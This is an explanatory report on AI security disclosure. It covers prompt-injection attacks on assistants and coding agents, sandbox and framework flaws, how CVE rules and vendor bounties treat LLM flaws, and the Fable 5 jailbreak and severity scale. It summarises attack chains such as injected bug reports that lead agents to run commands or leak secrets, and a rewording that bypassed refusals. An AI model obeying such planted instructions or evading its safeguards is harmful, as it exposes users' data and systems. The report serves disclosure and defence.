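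Nassi and colleagues rated 73 per cent of the threats they analysed as high to critical. They combined a rating for harm with a rating for likelihood, which is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. An attack that opens someone's windows, for example, would score 3 on four of these because it needs only a laptop, requires no expertise, takes less than a day to prepare and works at any time. It would score 2 on the other two because the attacker must know an e-mail address and the victim must ask Gemini an everyday question. The average is 2.67, or "very likely". The harm counts as severe because a burglar could climb in through an open window, so the overall risk is "very high".

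The researchers recalculated the risk on the same scale with Google's defences in place, and lowered it to between very low and medium. Because this rating is a calculation, it depends on how well the defences work in practice. Schneier (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, discussed the same research and saw "no way to block" prompt injections "as a class". The two views are compatible because a confirmation request can stop Gemini from opening a window even if the hidden instruction gets through, provided the user reads the request before agreeing.

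### Old bugs in new products

In December 2024, Nils Amiet of the security firm Kudelski Security spoke at a hacker conference in Hamburg about two flaws in an AI code-review tool. Afterwards, someone asked whether Amiet had looked at a competitor, CodeRabbit. Amiet describes what followed in *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (2025).

CodeRabbit reviews proposed changes to software and comments on them. The company advertised that it was reviewing a million repositories, the online stores where projects keep their code. The product also runs dozens of conventional code-checking tools, one of which was running outside the sandbox. Amiet used that tool to run code on CodeRabbit's servers. CodeRabbit's automatic review of the test warned of a critical security risk while the server ran the code. Amiet obtained the company's passwords and a key that allowed reading and changing customers' repositories,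 including private ones. A criminal could have used the key to put malware into programs that many people install.

Amiet reported the vulnerability on 24 January 2025. According to CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), staff disabled the tool within an hour, replaced the exposed passwords and keys within three hours and moved the tool into the sandbox within twelve. They found no sign that anyone else had got in. The vulnerability has no CVE, according to BeyondMachines' *CodeRabbit patches remote code execution flaw exposing repositories*. Customers did not need to install a fix because the fault was on CodeRabbit's servers.

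The attack exploited an ordinary failure to isolate untrusted code. SC Media reported that it relied on malicious prompts, but nothing in Amiet's write-up depends on manipulating a model. Amiet presented the attack on 7 August with Nathan Hamiel, who had reviewed AI proposals for Black Hat. Their team had examined more than a dozen AI tools for developers and found vulnerabilities in every one, according to Conference Intel's *Hack to the Future*. Hamiel complained that makers of such tools say they take security seriously but provide no way to report a vulnerability.

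A year later, Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal of Check Point found similar bugs in agent frameworks, the ready-made code developers use to build agents. In Claroty's podcast *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*, Tal counted 21 findings and 12 CVEs. morphic's *The Runtime Is the Bug* lists only eleven vulnerabilities, in six frameworks, for the talk on 5 August 2026. That list leaves out the infrastructure company Cloudflare, which Check Point covered in a separate talk.

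Check Point's post covers LangGraph, a framework with about 46.5 million downloads a month. One vulnerability let an attacker insert commands into a database search and choose what data the server loaded. A second made the server run that data as code. Together they gave the attacker every conversation the agent had ever had and the passwords to every system it could reach. LangGraph's makers worked with Check Point on the fixes and released patched versions. The vulnerabilities received three CVEs.

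The download figure is a poor measure of how many companies were in danger. The attack worked only if a company ran LangGraph itself, with one of two particular databases, and let users control the search. The hosted service run by LangGraph's makers used a different database and was safe.

Tal said that most of the 21 findings were simple to fix because they came from a missing check or a wrong calculation. Microsoft instead replaced the whole mechanism its framework used to save and reload an agent's state. *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework* (Callahan, 2026), a second-hand account that cites The Register, reports that Microsoft paid $10,000 for that finding. Google at first refused to call a flaw in its Agent Development Kit a bug, then fixed part of it and paid $3,133.70. Neither finding received a CVE.

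### Three coding agents with the same weakness

Elad Meged of Novee Security used both prompt injection and ordinary bugs to attack Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. Developers can set these coding agents to respond automatically when someone files a bug report or proposes a change on GitHub. The agent then reads a stranger's text while it has access to the project's passwords.

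Witts (2026) points out in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that Meged attacked the vendors' own repositories in their default configurations, so the vendors could not blame careless users. All three products had the same kind of weakness, in which one part of the software marked something as safe and a later part relied on that mark to do something more dangerous.

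Google published its advisory for Gemini CLI on 24 April 2026 with the maximum CVSS score of 10.0. The advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), covers two vulnerabilities. When Gemini CLI ran automatically, it trusted settings that came with a stranger's files, which could let the stranger run code on the machine without involving the model. In a mode that skips approval requests, it also did not enforce the user's detailed list of permitted commands, so a prompt injection could run code too. Google fixed both in one release and warned that the change would break some existing set-ups.

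Novee (2026) promoted its DEF CON talk with an exploit that needs no interaction with the model, and Google's advisory supports this for the first vulnerability. Witts wrote that Google had redesigned the agent's entire trust model, but the advisory describes only a change to how the tool behaves when no one is there to approve its actions.

More than one person found these problems. Google's advisory credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security. Lutra Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) reproduces the CVE record, which describes only the first vulnerability and credits Meged and Devansh Batham. This looks like rediscovery, though some of the three may have reported different parts.

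Meged found three vulnerabilities in Claude Code, the second and third after Anthropic had patched the one before. The first allowed a prompt injection in a bug report to run commands on the machine. Anthropic removed the agent's command-line access, and Meged then extracted passwords through file-reading commands that needed no approval. The last route was a public website that the agent had permission to contact. Anthropic issued several patches before it assigned CVE-2026-54316, according to *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026).

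In Codex, instructions that an attacker planted during one stage of an automated job carried over to a later stage with more privileges. OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and documented that the file carrying the instructions is untrusted. Underhill warns that other organisations with similar set-ups may still be vulnerable. Nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation of any of these flaws when they became public, according to PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD*.

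### Which fixes last?

Adding a missing check to a program stops every input the check covers. Once CodeRabbit's code-checking tool runs inside a sandbox, for example, the malicious code an attacker sends matters much less. As Bargury pointed out, a filter that looks for malicious text, like the one Microsoft apparently added to Copilot Studio, gives less assurance.

The record since 2024 mostly fits this. Zenity hijacked one Copilot product in 2024 and another in 2025. Google strengthened its Gemini assistants against prompt injection in 2025 and had to address it again a year later in Gemini CLI.

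In 2026, Zenity described another attack on ChatGPT in *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider*. It let an attacker create an agent with an employee's access to e-mail, calendar and cloud storage, and OpenAI has since fixed it. The consequences resemble those of the 2025 attack, but the cause was a vulnerability in the feature for building agents, so it doesn't show that the earlier prompt injection had come back.

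Claude Code fits this pattern less well. Its vulnerabilities were in ordinary software, yet Meged kept finding new ones. Each of Anthropic's patches closed one way to run commands or send data out, but text from a stranger could still influence the agent, so it was worth looking for other ways.

Ordinary software fixes can also limit the damage from prompt injection, though they don't make the model less likely to follow a hidden instruction. Gemini CLI now enforces its list of permitted commands regardless of what instructions the model has picked up, and OpenAI's separate stages stop an attacker's instructions from reaching the more privileged stage. Bargury recommended "hard boundaries" of this kind in 2025, and Lynch's co-speaker, Rich Harang, told developers to design their systems assuming that prompt injection will succeed.

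Even a flaw that is easy to fix may remain in some copies of the software. At Black Hat in 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi showed a group of vulnerabilities they called CoreBreak in agent software from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and the web-hosting company Vercel. The affected software could carry out commands that only appeared to come from the model. In several attacks the model never ran, so its safety training and filters made no difference. All three companies released fixes, according to The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026). AWS assigned its vulnerability CVE-2026-18830, with a CVSS score of 8.6, and fixed its hosted service without any action from customers.

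But a similar shortcut remained in Strands, the open-source code on which the researchers say that service is built. A comment in the code shows the shortcut is deliberate. In April someone proposed removing it and warned of this danger, but the proposal was closed on 19 June without being adopted. The Hacker News found the shortcut still there on 5 August. It is dangerous only if a developer lets untrusted people submit messages in a certain form or alter stored conversations, so some users of Strands are safe, but others may not know they need to check.

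### What the talks added

The table shows how far each case had got before the talk. A dash means that the accounts cited above don't give the information.

| Product | Reported | Fixed | CVE or bounty | Black Hat talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | — | — | — | August 2024 |
| ChatGPT with Google Drive | — | By the time of the talk | — | 6 August 2025 |
| Copilot Studio | — | Within two months of the report | Bounty | 6 August 2025 |
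| Salesforce Einstein | — | 11 July 2025 | — | 6 August 2025 |
| Cursor | — | Advice to change settings | — | 6 August 2025 |
| Gemini assistants (invitations) | 22 February 2025 | By 26 June 2025 | — | 6 or 7 August 2025 |
| CodeRabbit | 24 January 2025 | Within 12 hours | No CVE | 7 August 2025 |
| Gemini CLI | — | 24 April 2026 | CVE-2026-12537 | 5 August 2026 |
| Claude Code | — | Several patches before the talk | CVE-2026-54316 | 5 August 2026 |
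| Codex | — | Before the talk | — | 5 August 2026 |
| LangGraph | — | Before the talk | Three CVEs | 5 August 2026 |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | — | Before general release | $10,000, no CVE | 5 August 2026 |
| Google Agent Development Kit (Check Point's finding) | — | In part | $3,133.70, no CVE | 5 August 2026 |
| Cloudflare Workers | — | June 2026 | Bounties, no CVE | August 2026 |
| AWS AgentCore | — | By 31 July 2026 | CVE-2026-18830 | 5 or 6 August 2026 |

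AWS released its fix less than a week before the talk, which suggests that the date may have hurried the company, though how much is unclear without knowing when AWS received the report. CodeRabbit needed no such pressure, since it finished its repair more than six months before Amiet's talk. Google also seems to have changed its mind about its Agent Development Kit during private discussions, because the researchers could already report the partial fix and the bounty in their talk.

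The talks did more to inform users about flaws that vendors had handled quietly. Cloudflare runs many customers' programs on the same machine, and Tal said Check Point's attack could read any customer's secrets. Cloudflare rated two findings critical and paid what Tal called generous bounties. But it published neither a CVE nor an advisory, and told Check Point that this was the project's policy.

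This matters more because Cloudflare also distributes the software for other people to run, in addition to running it on its own servers. Tal gave the example of a developer who had settled on the January version and would hear of the danger only through the news. Security tools that warn developers about outdated components rely on advisories, and in this case there were none.

CodeRabbit's customers also learned more because of the researchers. The company published its detailed account on 19 August 2025, the same day as Amiet's write-up and almost seven months after the repair. The talk added less about Gemini CLI, since Google had already published an advisory in April and the CVE record in June. It mainly gave other developers the full attack chain and a method for checking their own agents.

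A talk can also lead to another discovery. Amiet might never have examined CodeRabbit without the question from the audience in Hamburg, and a private report to the maker of the first tool would not have prompted that question.

In some cases, presenting the flaws at Black Hat had no visible effect on the vendor. Twelve days after the talk, Amiet wrote that other vendors Kudelski had contacted had never replied and that their products were still vulnerable. His post doesn't name them, so it doesn't give attackers a list of targets, but customers can't tell whether they use one of those products.

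## Which language-model flaws count as vulnerabilities?

The industry has no agreed rule for which language-model flaws count as vulnerabilities. Each vendor responded differently to Check Point's reports in 2026. Google at first denied that one described a bug, and Cloudflare rated two critical but issued no CVE. The decision is mostly left to the vendors, and one that accepts a flaw as a vulnerability usually has to investigate it and may have to pay the finder and warn its customers.

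### The CVE definition

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) contain the closest thing to an official definition of a vulnerability. The rules took effect on 25 August 2026 and bind every organisation that issues CVEs. They define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, that is, to read something private, change something they shouldn't or stop the product working. The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that let someone break an "explicit or implicit security policy".

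A prompt injection that makes an agent forward a user's mail easily fits the definition of a vulnerability, because an outsider reads private messages. A jailbreak is a poor fit because it gives the user an answer the developer wanted to withhold, but nobody's data leaks and the service keeps running. It counts only if the developer's ban on, say, weapons advice is a security policy, and the rules don't specify whether it is. They also advise against counting a bypass of "inherently imperfect" detection, unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or the vendor made a specific mistake in building it. The advice doesn't mention language models, but a filter that catches most harmful requests and misses some looks like imperfect detection.

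The definition is also hard to apply to language models because they differ from ordinary software. The same prompt may get a refusal one minute and a full reply the next. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) compares the problem with a spam filter. People expect a spam filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed e-mail is of little use, and even thousands may lead only to a small update of the training data. A report is valuable when it describes an easy way to get past the filter reliably.

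A programmer also can't fix a flaw in a model by correcting a single line of code. The developer may have to retrain the model, change its design or limit its intended uses. This makes vulnerabilities harder to count, because the CVE rules assign separate numbers to problems that a vendor can fix independently. If a vendor blocks one wording of a prompt injection but another still works, the rules allow the second to be treated as either a new vulnerability or an incomplete fix of the old one.

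It is also hard to define what a language model is supposed to do. A calculator that returns five for two plus two is wrong, but nobody can write down every answer a general chatbot should give. A vendor can therefore say that a strange answer is within the range it expects.

One attack may work on models from many vendors. In ordinary software, this usually happens because the products share code, as with the EDK II firmware, and then they share one CVE. Products that don't share the vulnerable code should get separate CVEs. If a jailbreak counted as a vulnerability and worked on chatbots from three companies that trained their models separately, it would need three CVEs, even though the researcher found only one technique.

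If there is a secure way to use a technology, the CVE Program assigns a separate CVE to each product built on it that uses it insecurely. Otherwise, a single CVE covers them all. For prompt injection, the question is whether a developer can safely let a model read a stranger's text. Bargury and Harang advise putting firm limits around the model, which assumes that developers can at least contain the damage. On that assumption, each badly contained agent would be a separate vulnerability.

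### A wider term

Cattell belongs to DEF CON's AI Village, and Ghosh and Kaffee work at Hugging Face, which hosts open models. They proposed keeping "vulnerability" as it is and adding a wider term, "flaw", with its own disclosure process. The vendor would first publish an extended model card stating the system's intent (its purpose and expected performance) and its scope (its limits and known problems). A flaw would be unexpected behaviour that falls outside what the card describes, as it was at DEF CON in 2024.

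For example, a vendor might promise in a model card that its malware detector flags no more than one harmless file in a thousand. If the detector flags ten in a thousand, it has a flaw. But if a vendor releases a bare language model with a warning that it has no protection against prompt injection, a successful injection is not a flaw in that model.

In the process Cattell and colleagues proposed, a user reports a flaw by submitting a set of inputs and the outputs the model should not have produced. The vendor checks that the examples support the claim and compares them with the model card. If the vendor rejects the report, the user can appeal to an independent panel. The panel can ask for the vendor's private data to see whether the user picked unrepresentative examples, and can settle the matter without a public dispute. The vendor adds accepted examples to its tests and reruns them on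 later versions, since retraining can bring back an old flaw. Cattell and colleagues also wanted a catalogue of flaws modelled on the CVE list.

The proposal has an obvious weakness: a vendor can reduce its flaws by promising less. The Allen Institute did something like this at DEF CON in 2024, when it changed OLMo's model card to exclude legal advice. A "common use" clause is meant to limit the problem by bringing a purpose into scope once enough people use the model for it, even if the vendor never intended that use. But the proposal doesn't define how many people are enough, and at first each company would identify the common uses of its own model. The DEF CON event was meant to test the whole scheme, but it was a poor test of independent adjudication because the adjudication panel came from the vendor and its safety partner.

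Objectors think that a wider term would make reports less useful to the people who have to act on them. An administrator who sees a CVE expects to find a product to update. NVIDIA argues that models usually shouldn't get CVEs, because the real vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications that load them. NVIDIA releases its own models and would have to deal with such CVEs, but the AI working group of the CVE Program, which runs the catalogue, has come to a similar view. It told the program's board in October 2025 that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves (*CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2025).

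In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) illustrate the sceptical view with a spell-checker. It will correct the grammar of an abusive letter, but nobody could report that as a bug. They also found vendors struggling with large numbers of AI reports that had no security implications. A wider term would probably bring in more such reports, including some that security staff are badly placed to judge. Cattell and colleagues admit that a report accusing a model of bias may rest on a biased sample.

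The objection to CVEs for models is weaker against a separate catalogue, which would leave the CVE list unchanged. But a new catalogue would start without the scanners and company procedures that make a CVE hard to ignore.

### What 264 vendors accept

Piao and colleagues studied what vendors say they will accept. They took 264 companies from the research firm Gartner's lists of AI products and looked for their disclosure policies on bug bounty platforms and company websites and through search engines. They found 168 policies and no reporting channel for the other 96 companies, or 36 per cent. Only 48 companies, 18 per cent of the full sample, mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The researchers sorted every passage about AI by subject and used archived copies to trace changes up to August 2025.

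Companies that build models did better than the rest. Nearly half of them mentioned AI vulnerabilities, and only 8 per cent had no disclosure channel. Among makers of data-science platforms, 68 per cent had none, although those products are often harder for attackers to reach than a public chatbot.

Each of the study's best-known percentages is a share of only the few policies that name a particular class of problem, as the table shows.

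| Class | Policies that name it | Policies that accept it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucinations (invented facts) | 7 | 1 | 14% |

The paper's introduction gives 17 per cent for hallucinations, but the paper's counts give 14 per cent. The counts are so small that one more company accepting hallucinations would double the figure. The 71 per cent for prompt injection represents ten companies, less than 4 per cent of the sample, that had promised in writing to consider it.

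A company's written policy also doesn't always reflect what it does. Cursor's policy didn't mention AI vulnerabilities, but Piao and colleagues found that the company had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code, and had published an advisory.

They sorted the vendors into three postures:

- **Proactive (46 vendors).** These companies tell researchers how to report AI problems. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, encourage such reports and explain what qualifies. Another 29 simply add AI products or types of attack to their existing lists, and eight direct AI problems to a separate, unpaid contact.
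- **Silent (115 vendors).** They accept vulnerability reports, but their policies don't mention AI. For 49 of them, the bug bounty platform's form offers AI categories anyway, so a researcher can file a report without knowing whether the company wants it.
- **Restrictive (103 vendors).** Only seven of these explicitly refuse AI reports. The other 96 are the companies with no channel for reports of any kind, so "restrictive" may suggest more of a decision than they ever made.

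The most common reason companies gave for excluding something was that the reporter could not show a security impact. This reason appeared in eight policies. Seven policies excluded behaviour that the company expected from a model, five excluded results that could not be reproduced, and two excluded problems because a patch was impossible.

The researchers also compared the policies with 320 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26 per cent of the incidents and misinformation 15 per cent, and few policies cover either category. The comparison probably exaggerates the mismatch, because the database relies heavily on news reports and vulnerabilities that vendors fix quietly rarely make the news.

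### Where the largest developers draw the line

Policies that described the harm rather than the technique were the most likely to accept a problem. Microsoft's criteria also focus on harm. In August 2023, Microsoft extended its severity ratings to AI so that its engineers and outside researchers could discuss reports in the same terms (Microsoft, 2023). In the 2024 version of the table, Microsoft rates a prompt injection "critical" if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click on something, the rating drops to "important". If the attacker can only influence what the model writes, Microsoft treats it as a content issue and assesses it under separate principles. Getting a model to reveal its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, is out of scope.

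These criteria fit the "critical" rating that Microsoft gave Zenity's Copilot Studio attack in 2025, which needed no action by any employee.

Google opened a separate reward programme for AI in October 2025, after paying more than $430,000 for reports about its AI products. SecurityWeek reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues were out of scope, but Briefly's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists two prompt injections among Google's examples of bugs that qualify. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other sends a summary of the victim's e-mail to the attacker. The two accounts could both be right if Google excludes injections that only change what the model says and pays for those that let an outsider act on a user's account. The calendar invitation that opened the windows of a connected home would then qualify.

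Google also considers whether the AI adds anything to what an attacker could already do. Google (2023) excluded harmful answers that were already available online, and Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* still excluded them in early 2025.

The developers differ most over jailbreaks. In August 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report one. OpenAI excludes problems with what the model says from its general bug bounty, on the grounds that they are not separate vulnerabilities it can fix directly. But it runs another bounty, open only to researchers it accepts, for jailbreaks that get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic has a similar bounty. It also has an unpaid programme, open to anyone, for jailbreaks that get help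 with cyberattacks from its model Claude Fable 5. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes, though SpaceXAI refers people to a safety e-mail address instead.

Google justifies its exclusion by saying that a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who types it, and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. It also says that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, so it prefers users to report them through the product itself. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences, given a few examples, can block a whole class of jailbreaks. They add that Google's feedback forms let a user flag a bad answer but not explain the method that produced it. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and so has a professional interest in outside testing.

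Google is right that no developer has made a model immune to jailbreaks, but bug bounties have never depended on eliminating a whole class of problem. Companies pay for individual website vulnerabilities knowing that there will be more. The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session is reasonable when the result is a rude poem, but much weaker when it is weapons advice, because the people at risk aren't using the product.

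Anthropic's open programme suggests that a developer can handle jailbreak reports much like other security reports. But Anthropic may not have started the programme unprompted. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute it to outside pressure, after a reported jailbreak led to US government action that suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch.

### "Working as intended"

A flaw that clearly affects security can still fall outside a vendor's rules if the vendor intended the behavior. For example, a code comment describes the shortcut in the agent code Strands as deliberate, and the shortcut remained after a June 2026 proposal to remove it.

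One argument for the design is that the shortcut is dangerous only in applications that lack certain access controls, and many of those applications need the controls anyway. But AWS accepted that a similar shortcut in its hosted service was a vulnerability.

The CVE rules on default settings offer a way to judge such cases. A default whose security behaviour is surprising or poorly documented should count as a vulnerability, but one that is well documented and widely known need not. A comment in the source code is weak documentation, since many developers never read the code they build on.

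### When an AI flaw gets a CVE

The idea of assigning CVEs to AI flaws is older than ChatGPT. The Software Engineering Institute's *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021) asked what would happen if machine-learning flaws received them. One CVE had already been assigned to a weakness in an e-mail security product that let an attacker build a copy of its model. At a board meeting, the CVE Program (2023) noted that organisations might not realise they could already request CVEs for AI. In 2024 prompt injection was added to a companion catalogue of weakness types, according to the vulnerability database of CIRCL (2024), Luxembourg's computer incident response centre.

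Under the current rules, an organisation should assign a CVE if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the product is within its remit, and the details are public or soon will be. It may not refuse solely because the product is AI or runs in the cloud. The vendor usually gets the first chance to decide. If the vulnerability is already public and the vendor refuses or fails to answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation must make its own judgement and can have someone else assign the number. While the vulnerability is still secret, a researcher who disagrees with the vendor must use a dispute procedure.

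Under a rule added in August 2026, a vendor loses its right to decide first unless it offers a way to request a CVE without terms that prevent publication of the record.

The CVE record for a prompt injection in GitLab, a platform for storing and developing code, shows how such records help users. The record, reproduced by CIRCL, lists three ranges of affected versions, so an administrator running 17.8.1 can see that 17.8.2 has the fix. It also classifies the weakness, credits the finder and includes a US government assessment that found no known exploitation but rated the technical impact "total". The links to the full bug report require permission, so users can learn about the flaw without the method being public.

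Many companies use language models only through the developer's servers. When the developer fixes a flaw there, customers have nothing to install, so the developer may see no need for a CVE. Under the rules, a CVE is expected only for a vulnerability that has become or will become public, and the strongest advice to publish applies when there is a risk of significant harm or when somebody else needs to act or assess their risk. A developer that considers the matter closed can easily decide that neither the expectation nor the advice applies, and disclose nothing.

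Cattell and colleagues also point to practical obstacles. Users often can't see which version of a hosted model they are using, and after a fix nobody outside the provider can reproduce the problem. But the CVE rules do provide for hosted services. They include a tag for vulnerabilities that exist only in such services, and a record can identify the affected product by dates instead of version numbers. AWS, for example, assigned a CVE to a vulnerability in its hosted agent service.

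Zafran's *No CVE No Problem*, a post by a company that sells vulnerability management, points out that without a CVE record, scanners lack the information to look for a flaw. Customers also can't tell whether a fix covers the product they use. If an attacker could have read a company's files through its AI assistant for three months, a fix does nothing about any files already taken. The company needs the dates to know which logs to check.

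## How severe is a jailbreak, and who decides?

Software vulnerabilities have a severity scale, CVSS, but in June 2026 the AI industry had no accepted equivalent for jailbreaks. That month, the US government considered a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model, serious enough to restrict who could use the model, while Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor.

### Three days from launch to shutdown

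Anthropic released two versions of one model on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, went to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous requests about cyberattacks. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

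Within two days, researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and a Glasswing partner.

Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day.

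That version comes from two sources familiar with Amazon, and other reports suggest the conversation was less accidental. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Axios reported that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its findings, and that at least five other companies called them that evening or the next morning. Amazon says only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

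According to Anthropic, the government gave it 90 minutes at 1 p.m. on Friday to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it didn't explain. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export control directive that barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either model without government approval. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. The US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model that the public was already using.

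The two sides still disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic denied this in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Both may be describing the same conversation, in which Amodei argued that the jailbreak was too narrow to justify withdrawing the model.

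Amazon reported the jailbreak to Anthropic first, as coordinated disclosure requires. But the report reached the government within two days of the launch, and the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes, whereas researchers usually give vendors 90 days. The dispute also revealed the existence of a working jailbreak for Fable more than two weeks before Anthropic announced a fix.

There is a case for telling the government early. An embargo assumes that the vendor can protect the people at risk by shipping a fix. But if a jailbroken model helps someone attack a bank, the bank may have no relationship with Anthropic. Bessent was also already leading the government's response to Mythos's threat to the financial system. Whether these reasons justified going to the government so soon depends on how severe the jailbreak was.

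### How bad was the Fable jailbreak?

On the evening of the shutdown, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the findings as "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" that other public models could discover without any jailbreak. In the company's later tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could also produce the exploit demonstration.

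Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security. According to her account, quoted in Willison (2026), the researchers used open-source code with known CVEs and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to fix the code instead. They then needed several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considered this "the model working as intended", because defenders need this kind of help. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), she found the jailbreak easy but thought that Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

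Her review supports Anthropic's description of the report, though it doesn't fully settle how dangerous the bypass was. A model may recognise a known vulnerability from its training data, so a test on known CVEs is weak evidence of whether the same rewording would make Fable find new ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but outsiders would need the researchers' prompts and code to check this.

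Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities, but Anthropic says they gave it only verbal evidence. Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. The government also had other reasons to distrust the company. The two had fought over military use of Anthropic's models, and the National Security Agency was pushing for export controls before Fable's launch, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. The directive is therefore a poor guide to how severe officials thought the jailbreak was.

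Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Fable passes a blocked request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

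The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, programmers get more refusals so that the classifier can block something an attacker could get from another company's model.

Press accounts said that officials had wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which no developer can provide. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST published a proof that no finite set of safeguards can stop every adversarial prompt, as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains. A government that wants to act on jailbreaks therefore has to choose which ones matter, and in June neither the government nor Anthropic had a published standard for choosing.

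### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft standard that it had worked on with Amazon and other Glasswing partners. The standard's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 ("informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 ("critical"). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get the level.

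| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools can already do it | It greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or task it works on | One vulnerability | Many different offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two attempts |
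| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or almost as easy to find |

The first axis, capability gain, concerns expertise in hacking, while the third, ease of weaponisation, concerns expertise in handling language models. A jailbreak that gives an expert hacker something new but takes weeks of careful prompting would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation. Anthropic also lowers the capability score if many of the model's answers are wrong, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out the good ones.

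If capability gain is zero, the assessment stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy or widely known it is. Otherwise, the calculated level is a minimum, which the assessor may raise but not lower. The assessor may raise it, for example, if the jailbreak produces a single very dangerous answer, if the weakness will take a long time to fix, or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with other known ones.

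*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two examples of Anthropic's ratings. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces the kind of database attack found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

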